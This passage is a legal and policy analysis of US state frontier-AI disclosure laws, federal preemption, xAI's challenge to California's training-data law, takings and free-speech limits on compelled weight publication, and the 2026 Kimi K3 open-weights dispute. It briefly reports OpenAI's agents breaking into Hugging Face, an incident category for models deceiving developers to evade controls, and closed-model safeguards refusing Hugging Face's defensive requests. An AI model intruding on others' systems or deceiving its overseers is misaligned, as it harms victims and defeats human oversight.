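| Items disclosed | Safety framework, release reports, internal-risk summaries, incidents within 15 days | The same, but incidents within 72 hours, plus a statement of ownership | The same as New York, plus a yearly audit report |
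| Recipients | Public for frameworks and release reports; Office of Emergency Services for the rest | Public for frameworks and release reports; an office in the Department of Financial Services for the rest | Public for frameworks, release reports and redacted audits; the state emergency agency and Attorney General for incidents |
| Redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | The same, but the auditor sees the full documents |
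| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, then $3 million each | $1 million for the first violation, then $3 million each |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for ownership statements and whistleblower rules; January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Weights | Describe and follow a plan to protect unreleased weights; no duty to publish | The same | The same |

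New York's office has the broadest power to extend disclosure, as it may consider additional requirements to report or publish "information to facilitate safety and transparency". The act's examples are information about what followed an incident, plans for sharing information, and copies of the frameworks. Requiring companies to disclose a model's weights would stretch this power considerably, particularly because the same law requires them to explain how they keep unreleased weights from others.

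### Whether published frameworks make companies accountable

Publication can improve accountability because outsiders can compare a company's behaviour with what it published. A company that broke its White House commitments of 2023 risked only its reputation. In California, a large developer can face a civil penalty for failing to follow its published framework or for making a materially false statement about it, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

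The laws also bind companies that would prefer not to take part. California's legislature found that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that some reported too little or too inconsistently. Wang and colleagues' scores support this finding, since most companies earned no points for weight security. Any of those companies that counts as a large developer under SB 53 must now publish something about weight security.

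Critics can reply that companies still choose what to disclose. The California Assembly committee's analysis states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A company sets its own danger threshold, chooses its own tests and summarises the results. Because the law punishes a company for breaking its own promises, a cautious lawyer will advise it to make fewer and vaguer ones. A developer with a detailed framework therefore takes on more legal risk than a competitor with a weak one.

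The penalty is also too small to change this calculation by itself. A company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that California can fine, risks at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for one violation:

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2%

The EU's 3% limit is 15 times as high as the Californian figure. The Californian percentage is even lower for larger companies, though one investigation might find several violations.

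Evidence from the law's first year is limited because much of the reporting is secret. California's public records law does not apply to the incident reports and internal-risk summaries that companies have filed since January. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on incidents, with the details combined and the names removed. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Even then, readers will not be able to tell which company had an incident or check whether a company left one out.

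The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is an early test of California's requirement to report critical safety incidents. Three of the four categories of incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in may therefore depend on what the agents did to OpenAI rather than on the damage to Hugging Face.

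This is a serious gap in a law meant to warn officials early. The legislature created part of this gap by limiting several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. The federal notification rule that OpenAI proposed in September 2026 would cover the Hugging Face case without requiring an injury.

On balance, the frameworks improve on voluntary promises because a false statement now has legal consequences. They are most useful where a company has made a specific claim that someone can check, but they do little about a weak safety plan that the company follows.

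### What independent audits would add

The Attorney General needs evidence from inside a company to prove that it has broken its framework. Whistleblowers may provide some, and California protects employees responsible for managing these risks. An auditor can look for it routinely. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a change from relying on companies' own accounts to independent verification.

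Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, and to delay release if the score exceeds a set limit. The company then writes in its release report that the model passed. In California, outsiders see only that summary, but in Illinois an auditor could ask for the test records, compare their dates with the release date, and check whether managers changed the limit after seeing the result.

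SB 315 gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted copies of published documents. A developer may require auditors to read the material on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. Casper and colleagues proposed much the same safeguards for white-box audits. But the act requires an audit of compliance and does not specifically give the auditor access to the model. To check who can copy the weights, an auditor needs access lists and server logs more than the weights themselves.

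Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. In the report, the auditor must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material failures and assess its internal controls. Outsiders receive less under the White House Accord, whose auditors report to a committee of the company's board. However, Illinois officials who request the report also receive a redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who knows what the company removed.

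Audits will not correct a weak framework. In the biological weapons example, the company might set its limit so high that no foreseeable model would reach it. The auditor could then report full compliance without having found any evidence that the company's models are safe. SB 315 allows the auditor to make recommendations, but only on how to comply better with the law.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The act bars either from having a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result, but the auditor still has a reason to want to be hired again the next year. A state could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors itself. The audit requirement begins in January 2028, so there are no results yet to show how strict the audits will be.

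### Federal attempts to override the states

Technology companies have asked Congress to replace the state laws with one national standard, a step lawyers call preemption. Their first major attempt failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

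President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a statement that federal rules could override a conflicting state law such as Colorado's AI Act. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute.

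Lawsuits can put pressure on lawmakers even before a court rules. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI act, which mainly concerned uses such as hiring. In May 2026, before any court had decided the cases, the state replaced the act with a law based on notices. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

Congress could override state laws more securely. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The table of contents of the draft bill lists a report on the security of model weights, data centres and open-source software (U.S. House of Representatives, *The Great American AI Act*, 2026).

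On 23 July they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which covers developers of models above 10^26 operations. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. The audits under Illinois's law have not begun, so the meaning of "new" would matter a great deal to that state.

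The industry's main argument is the cost of complying with many different rules. Its trade group, CCIA, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. The argument is also weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the three frontier laws so similar that they amount to a national standard in practice. A company can meet all three incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a better example of conflicting rules at a debate on 1 December, citing laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the data needed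 to do so.

At the same event, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, a Republican who plans to reintroduce a bill on safety plans and incident reports, objected to a three-year freeze on state action. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, as quoted by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. In November, the National Governors Association had proposed that the federal government oversee national and international risks while states govern the use of AI in areas they already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. This division would protect state laws on hiring or children's safety better than state laws on catastrophic risk.

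The political balance has since moved towards the states. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause into a floor, which would let more protective state laws stand. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

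A federal floor would probably preserve Illinois's audit requirement if the federal law required no audits. It would be harder to compare laws that are each stricter in a different respect. For example, Congress might give companies 15 days to report an incident and require them to notify the victims, while a state set a 72-hour deadline but required no notice to victims. Congress would have to specify in the statute who decides which law is more protective, or leave that decision to the courts.

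## xAI's lawsuit against California and the limits on compelled disclosure

Courts can also block a state's disclosure law if it violates the US Constitution. Elon Musk's company xAI has asked the courts to block AB 2013, California's law on training data. No American court has ruled on a duty to publish model weights, because no legislature has created one, but the xAI case shows which arguments a developer would use against such a duty.

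### What AB 2013 requires

Governor Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system, free or for payment, must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind it. The duty covers systems released since the start of 2022. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), which reprints much of the first ruling in the case, lists twelve topics that a summary must address:

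- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- the number of data points, which may be a range, and their types
- whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, personal information or aggregate consumer information
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose, and how the developer cleaned or changed them
- when the developer collected the data and first used them, and whether it used synthetic (computer-generated) data

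The law's disclosure requirements are modest. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its model Grok on one of her drawings. She may learn from a summary which dataset to check and when the company collected it, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. The EU's training summary has the same limit.

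AB 2013 exempts systems used only for security, for flying aircraft or for national defence. It has no enforcement clause. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the Attorney General to enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition.

### xAI's claims

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of AB 2013 as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The next day the company posted a short summary that, it said, revealed no secrets. It then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it until the case was over. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets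 out three constitutional claims.

The property claim rests on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. xAI said it had trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their size and its methods of cleaning them. It gave the example of legal data. Many developers train on court websites, but one that also finds a less obvious source, or assembles a private collection of briefs, may build a better legal model. If it has to name the source, its competitors can get the same data.

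xAI also argued that the state had changed the rules after it had invested. It began developing models in the spring of 2023, and legislators introduced AB 2013 in January 2024. This helps with Grok-1, which came out in November 2023. It helps much less with Grok-3 and Grok-4, which xAI released in 2025, after Newsom had signed the law.

The speech claim is based on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. xAI argued that California was forcing it to speak, and that the exemptions for security, aviation and defence favoured some viewpoints over others. It also argued that the information would be useless to ordinary customers, who care about how a model performs.

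Finally, xAI called the law too vague to obey. The legislature had not defined "dataset" or "data point", and the company said it could not tell whether a high-level summary meant 100 words or 100 pages.

### The ruling of March 2026

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction. He accepted that xAI could sue, because California would not rule out enforcing the law against the company, but found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win any of its three claims.

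The property claim failed for lack of detail. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Bernal accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret. But xAI had written about the industry in general and acknowledged that many developers' datasets overlap. It had not claimed that its own datasets were unique or unusually large or small, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. A company can provide such details without giving away its secrets, since courts let parties file sensitive evidence under seal.

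xAI also has to explain why its competitors managed to comply. Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both posted summaries without suing, and that OpenAI's was particularly general. If California accepts summaries like these, xAI will find it hard to show that the law demands anything valuable.

The outcome of the speech claim depends on how strictly a court examines the law. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most laws fail. Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to much regulation of commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. Under the most lenient test, which covers disclosure of plain, uncontroversial facts about a product, the state must show little more than that the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome.

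Bernal chose intermediate scrutiny. He reasoned that AB 2013 gives people information for deciding which AI model to use, so it concerns commercial speech even though a summary is not an advertisement. A customer who plans to rely on a model's medical answers, for example, might want to know whether the developer trained it on medical data. Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use such information.

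He was less certain about the rest of the test, because later evidence might show that the summaries were of little use or that the law went further than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its speech claim, but a preliminary injunction requires that success be likely.

On the question of vagueness, Bernal pointed to the list of topics that follows the words "high-level summary", according to extracts published by The Volokh Conspiracy. He also noted that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint.

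### The state of the appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In May its lawyers called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. California and its supporters want the judges to apply the most lenient test. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, took the side of disclosure. In the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) it argues that a few large companies control what the public knows about AI systems, and that transparency laws can break this monopoly.

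The judges heard the case on 18 November 2026 and appeared sceptical of xAI, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). They referred to the court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate change. Popular AI found no published decision as of 28 November.

The climate decision, issued nine days before the hearing, helps California but also limits what a state can make companies disclose. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California's Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that the court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court blocked a requirement to report the emissions of suppliers and customers, treating those reports as non-commercial speech because the emissions come from other businesses, and companies often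 have to estimate them. A developer's choice of training data looks like part of its own operations. Disclosing whether strangers' web pages contain copyrighted or personal material is a little closer to what the court blocked, though the developer holds the data and can check.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports lawyers' concern that a ruling for xAI under strict scrutiny would endanger the safety disclosures required by California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. A ruling on property or vagueness grounds would threaten them less. SB 53, for instance, allows developers to redact trade secrets, while AB 2013 does not.

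### Why weights are a harder case than summaries

Bernal doubted that a short summary would reveal any secret. A developer fighting a duty to publish its weights would not face this doubt, because the weights are the product. Under California and federal law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The weights of a leading closed model easily meet the first condition. The developer can prove the second with the precautions companies promised the White House in 2023, such as limiting which employees can access the weights. It could not claim secrecy for weights it had already released, as xAI did with Grok-1 in March 2024.

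Other kinds of intellectual property offer little protection. Musser (2026) argues in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that copyright requires a human author, while weights are produced by a mathematical process. A patent requires an invention that the applicant can define precisely and that is more than an abstract idea, but much progress in AI comes from better data, more computing and accumulated know-how.

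An inventor whose patented machine appears in a public register can still sue anyone who copies it, but trade-secret protection ends with publication.

Competitors can already get part of a closed model's value by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. This makes the weights somewhat less valuable as a secret, but distillation produces an imitation and doesn't reveal the weights themselves.

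### The precedents on trade secrets

The Supreme Court's main decision on compelled disclosure of trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell a pesticide, Monsanto had to submit its research data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which could use the data to judge competitors' applications and could publish some of the data. The Court held that trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause, and that whether the government had taken them depended on what it had promised. The statute guaranteed confidentiality from 1972 to 1978, so a company that submitted secrets in those years could demand compensation if the EPA violated the guarantee by using or disclosing them. After 1978 the statute specified how the agency would use the data, so a company that applied anyway had no reasonable expectation of further protection.

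*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) went further. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them. The federal appeals court for New England struck the requirement down. Musser calls this the only time a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publishing a secret destroys all of its value, which makes it a taking automatically. The other would keep that automatic rule for land, but found a taking under the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), a dispute over building an office tower above a railway station. A court using that test weighs three factors:

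1. how much economic value the rule destroys
2. how far it upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably invested
3. the character of the government's action, in particular whether it resembles seizing property or is an ordinary adjustment of rights and duties

California falls under the Ninth Circuit, which has been less receptive to takings claims. Oregon requires drug companies to report pricing information and lets officials publish trade secrets if the public interest requires it. A district court found this to be a taking. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), declining to apply an automatic rule and finding that none of the *Penn Central* factors helped the companies. The ruling may not extend to model weights, because the companies had challenged the law as a whole and, according to the law blog Inverse Condemnation, Oregon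 had not published any trade secrets. The industry association, PhRMA (2026), asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that it would leave drug companies with no takings claim.

### A law requiring publication

Suppose a state required every company that sells access to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to post the weights online within 30 days of release. One company expects its new model to earn $900 million in profit, but only $200 million if others can download the model and offer it more cheaply. The company might challenge the law as follows.

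1. **Property.** The weights are secret, valuable and well guarded, so they are very probably a trade secret, and *Monsanto* makes trade secrets property.
2. **Automatic taking.** The company argues that publication ends its right to exclude others, and that losing this right is a taking whatever the other factors show. xAI made the same argument about its datasets. A court that followed *Stolfi* would reject it and go on to *Penn Central*.
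3. **Economic effect.** The loss depends on what the court measures. The secret loses all its value, but the model loses ($900 million − $200 million) ÷ $900 million, or about 78%. Either figure favours the company.
4. **Expectations.** If the company trained the model before the legislature acted, it invested under laws that protected its secret. If it started training afterwards, it knew the terms, and the state can compare it to a pesticide company after 1978.
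5. **Character of the action.** The state is not limiting how the company uses its property. It is making the company give the property to everyone, including competitors, which resembles a seizure.

The company would probably win on models it had already trained. For later models, the fourth factor weighs against it, and the result is hard to predict because courts have decided few such cases.

A legislature could reduce the economic effect by allowing a delay before publication. If the company could sell access for two years first, it might already have received most of the $900 million. The weights of an old model would then reveal much less of value, although the company could argue that they still show how it builds new ones.

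### A law requiring confidential access

Suppose the state instead required the company to let a regulator's experts test the model on the company's own machines. The experts could inspect the weights but not copy them, and they would have to keep what they learned secret. The European Commission already has a similar power over models sold in the EU.

The weights are the same property as before, but they stay secret after the inspection, so little of the argument for an automatic taking remains. If staff and equipment for the tests cost the company $2 million, that is about 0.2% of its expected profit. Companies in many industries expect safety inspections, and examining a product for danger is an ordinary form of state regulation. When the Supreme Court strengthened the right to exclude visitors from land in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), it said health and safety inspections will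 generally not be takings.

The company would have a stronger case against the details, such as a requirement to give the regulator its own copy of the weights without adequate security, or a rule that let officials later publish what they found. A clear promise of secrecy protects the company and makes disclosure more expensive for the state, because under *Monsanto* the promise can give the company a claim to compensation if the state breaks it.

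### Ways to defend a publication law

Musser suggests several ways in which governments could defend disclosure rules, and each one works less well for weights than for safety information.

States have traditionally had more freedom to regulate property when they are protecting public health. A state could argue that publishing weights lets independent researchers find dangers that the company missed. But in the tobacco case, the court required more than a possible benefit before a state could destroy valuable secrets, even though cigarettes were already known to kill. The state would also have to explain why confidential testing was not enough, and answer those who think that releasing weights increases the danger.

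Governments can sometimes take property without payment in an emergency, as when firefighters destroy a house to stop a fire. An emergency might justify seizing access to a model that is attacking hospitals, but it is much harder to think of one that giving the model to everybody would remedy. A permanent duty covering every new model is also hard to present as an emergency measure.

A legislature could require developers to publish their weights as a condition of a licence to sell powerful models. This approach has the best support in *Monsanto*, because a company that accepts known terms cannot easily object to them later. Some legal scholars think companies lose any claim if the statute never promised secrecy, while others think the Constitution forbids the government to make people give up a right in exchange for permission to do business. Pesticides need a permit because they are poisonous,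 and the Court accepted that disclosure served that permit scheme. A state that created a licence mainly to obtain the weights would have a weaker case.

The simplest solution is to pay developers, because the Takings Clause allows the government to take property for public use if it compensates the owner. In *Monsanto* the Court approved a system in which companies first went to arbitration over the value of their data. Musser recommends a similar procedure because it makes a court less likely to strike down the whole law. Compensation might be small or nothing for a training-data summary, but it would be about $700 million for the imagined model and $7 billion for ten such models. The law would then work more as a programme for buying frontier models and giving them away than as a transparency rule.

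### Compelling speech and forbidding it

A developer told to publish its weights might also claim that the state was forcing it to speak. This argument is stronger for documents than for weights. A summary of training data is a statement in English to the public, which is why Bernal had to apply the First Amendment to it. It is an open question whether a file of billions of numbers is speech, and the answer also affects a government's power to forbid publication.

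People who see a ban on publishing weights as censorship usually start with the case of Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s and needed the State Department's permission to publish it. The Ninth Circuit held that his source code was protected speech because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing. The opinion is therefore not binding, but other courts adopted its reasoning.

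Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the reasoning does not extend to weights. A programmer can read source code, but even an expert cannot tell what a list of weights means without running the model or analysing it with a computer. Weights are mainly used to instruct a machine, like object code, the ones and zeros into which a computer translates a program. The Ninth Circuit expressly left object code out of its ruling.

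One objection is that researchers do learn from weights by studying them. Rozenshtein answers with an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make padlocks speech. If it did, every object would be speech about itself.

He allows two exceptions. First, people may have a free-speech right to use a model, as they do to play a video game, and a ban on weights could interfere with that right. He thinks the problem is small because most people use models through a company's servers. This argument is less convincing for someone who needs to run a model privately, such as a journalist with confidential documents. The second exception is posting weights as a protest. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing the message.

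Even a court that treated weights as speech might uphold a restriction. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court held that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach a similar view of weights. They expect courts to permit a licensing system for releasing dangerous AI models if it has proper procedural safeguards. They think classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because it would silence scientists and the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable danger.

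By the same reasoning, the First Amendment gives a closed developer little protection if a state demands its weights, so the developer would have to rely mainly on property rights. Confidential access raises even fewer free-speech problems. According to Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you*, after *Stolfi* the Ninth Circuit applies strict scrutiny to requirements to report to the government only if they compel a political or ideological statement.

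### Source code in trade agreements

International trade law also limits compelled disclosure. Companies have long feared that a foreign government would demand a program's source code in exchange for market access and pass the code to a local competitor, so the United States wrote protections into its trade agreements. Article 19.16 of its agreement with Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, forbids each government to require access to source code owned by a person of another member country, or to algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software.

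The clause makes an exception for regulators and courts, which may require the code for a specific investigation, inspection or proceeding if there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. This would cover a regulator examining a particular model after an accident. A rule that demanded access to every model before it went on sale would be easier to challenge.

It is doubtful that such clauses cover weights, which are neither source code nor an algorithm written out in source code. A developer might reply that the clauses are meant to prevent forced transfer, and that weights are now the most valuable part of the software. The clauses would also not protect an American company from an American law, and companies cannot enforce them themselves. A Canadian developer that objected to an American law requiring publication would have to persuade the Canadian government to bring the dispute.

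The United States had pressed for a similar clause in talks on digital trade at the World Trade Organization. On 25 October 2023, the Office of the US Trade Representative withdrew its support for that proposal and for others on the movement and storage of data. It said governments needed room to regulate technology companies while Congress was still debating new rules. Business groups protested that the withdrawal would expose American software to foreign demands, while consumer groups and labour unions welcomed it. The text that most participating countries agreed in July 2024 contains no source-code clause, and the United States did not endorse it.

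President Biden signed his executive order on AI five days after the withdrawal, but the order only required companies to submit reports, not to open their models. By withdrawing, the government kept a future disclosure law possible but did not propose one. The clause in the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada stayed in force.

### Inspection in lawsuits

People who sue a developer can sometimes get access to information that isn't public. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant evidence, and a judge can restrict who sees trade secrets and under what conditions. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors claimed that OpenAI had copied their books to train its models. A September 2024 order allowed their lawyers and experts, once they had signed confidentiality agreements, to examine training data on a secured computer without an internet connection.

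xAI cited that order in its own case as evidence that courts regard training data as secret. It is equally good evidence that a court can compel a company to show its secrets to an opponent without destroying them. A judge could treat weights in the same way. In a copyright case, for example, an expert with access to the weights could test more thoroughly whether a model had memorised a book.

This kind of access is a poor substitute for a transparency law. Someone must have a legal claim to which the material is relevant and be able to pay for years of litigation. The lawyers cannot publish what they find unless it comes out at trial, and many cases settle before then.

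### Musk's claim that OpenAI promised openness

A company could also bind itself to publish, and Musk argued that OpenAI had done so. Musk, whose own company later fought disclosure in California, sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024. He claimed that he had helped found and fund OpenAI on the understanding that it would develop AI for humanity's benefit and share its technology. Among other things, he asked the court to order OpenAI to make its research and technology available to the public. No other major case has come as close to demanding a closed developer's weights.

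The evidence for a firm promise was thin. OpenAI said in its 2015 founding certificate that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The words "seek" and "when applicable" leave much to the company's judgment. OpenAI also published a January 2016 email in which Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the technology advanced, and that OpenAI did not have to share all its science. Musk replied that he agreed.

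Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court that August. By the time it reached trial in spring 2026, the main dispute was whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity by turning it into a profitable business. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. Musk said he would appeal. The court therefore did not decide what OpenAI had promised, and nobody ordered it to publish anything.

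State attorneys general supervise charities, so they had more power than Musk over OpenAI's charitable purpose. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure in October 2025, they obtained commitments on safety and on the nonprofit's control of the business, but no commitment to release model weights.

A more precise promise would be easier to enforce. A foundation that pays for a model could set a deadline in the funding contract for the developer to publish the weights, and sue if the developer missed it. A court might still award money instead of ordering the release, and the contract would bind only a developer that chose to sign it.

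## Kimi K3 and the 2026 dispute over open weights

No court or legislature has yet forced a developer to publish its weights. In the summer of 2026, American officials considered restricting weights that a Chinese company had chosen to publish.

On 16 July Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion weights. It published the weights on Hugging Face on 27 July. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, a trade publication's account of the dispute, the files total about 1.56 terabytes:

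1.56 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 2.8 × 10^12 weights ≈ 0.56 bytes per weight

This suggests that Moonshot stored most of the weights at about 4 bits each. Someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download all the weights in about three and a half hours, though few people own the equipment to run the model.

Moonshot's licence lets people run and fine-tune K3 themselves. Companies with large consumer products must credit Moonshot, and companies that earn high revenue from selling K3 as a service need a separate agreement. Under the G7's grades, K3 would therefore be Weights Available AI rather than Open Weights AI. The licence would probably also disqualify K3 from the EU's exemption for open models.

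K3 came close to the best closed models. It scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines results from many tests. That was about three points behind the leading closed model and six ahead of GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June. A combined score can hide large differences between subjects. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) found the best Chinese open models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months in 2025. The three-point gap dates from the week Moonshot published the weights, and any new closed model could widen it.

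### The distillation accusation

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science policy office, claimed in a post on X that Moonshot had built K3 by distillation, using answers from Anthropic's Fable model. He described the operation as covert and industrial in scale, and also alleged that Moonshot had used export-restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese companies whose distillation amounted to intellectual property theft.

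A Moonshot executive, Huang Zhenxin, had denied distillation the day before Kratsios's post and credited K3's gains to the company's own architecture. ComplexDiscovery cites a CNN report that several outside researchers also questioned whether Moonshot could have distilled Fable on such a scale in the short time between Fable 5's public release and K3's completion. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) described distillation as strongly suspected, but found no evidence that K3 had learned from Mythos, another Anthropic model.

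In September, Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with its models linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The same month, OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to an effort to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models. Both accusers compete with Moonshot, and Anthropic's total covers several companies.

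The total still gives an idea of scale. If each exchange contained 1,000 word fragments, for example, the collection would come to:

200,000,000 × 1,000 = 200 billion fragments

That is small compared with the trillions of fragments used in a model's main training, but very large for the later rounds that teach it particular tasks. Distillation could therefore have noticeably improved K3 without accounting for most of its ability.

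Publishing K3's weights did not settle the matter, because nobody can tell from the weights how the developer produced them. The useful evidence would be API logs, payment records and Moonshot's own records of its training data. Even a disclosure law like California's AB 2013 would help only a little, because it requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data but not whose model generated it.

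### The industry letter

Some officials responded to K3 by considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July nearly 200 start-ups, organised as the Little Tech Association, asked President Trump not to ban them, arguing that a ban would raise small companies' costs and entrench a few large American suppliers. Larger companies issued their own letter two days later. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) credits Microsoft with organising it. The letter began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, and had 235 by 2 August. OpenAI, Google and Amazon joined after the first version appeared.

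Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights let schools, hospitals and small companies use advanced AI without training a model or paying the prices charged for frontier models. It says customers can also keep their data and switch suppliers, and that competition among the companies that run the models lowers prices.

The signatories acknowledge that developers lose control of released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Safeguards on the leading closed models had just blocked Hugging Face's requests for help in defending itself against OpenAI's agents, so it had turned to GLM-5.2. This is good evidence that a defender sometimes needs a model that no supplier can switch off. It is weaker evidence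 about the general balance between attack and defence, because attackers can download GLM-5.2 too.

The signatories asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for investment in shared datasets and testing tools. They wanted lawmakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to address unlawful extraction through narrow laws that do not restrict ordinary distillation. They did not ask lawmakers to require developers to publish weights. Such a requirement would have hurt OpenAI and Google, which earn money from closed models.

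Many signatories had a commercial interest in the outcome. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia gains from every new model that needs its chips. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* says Meta's open models undercut rivals without hurting its advertising business. Cloud companies can rent out servers to run open models, whoever trained them.

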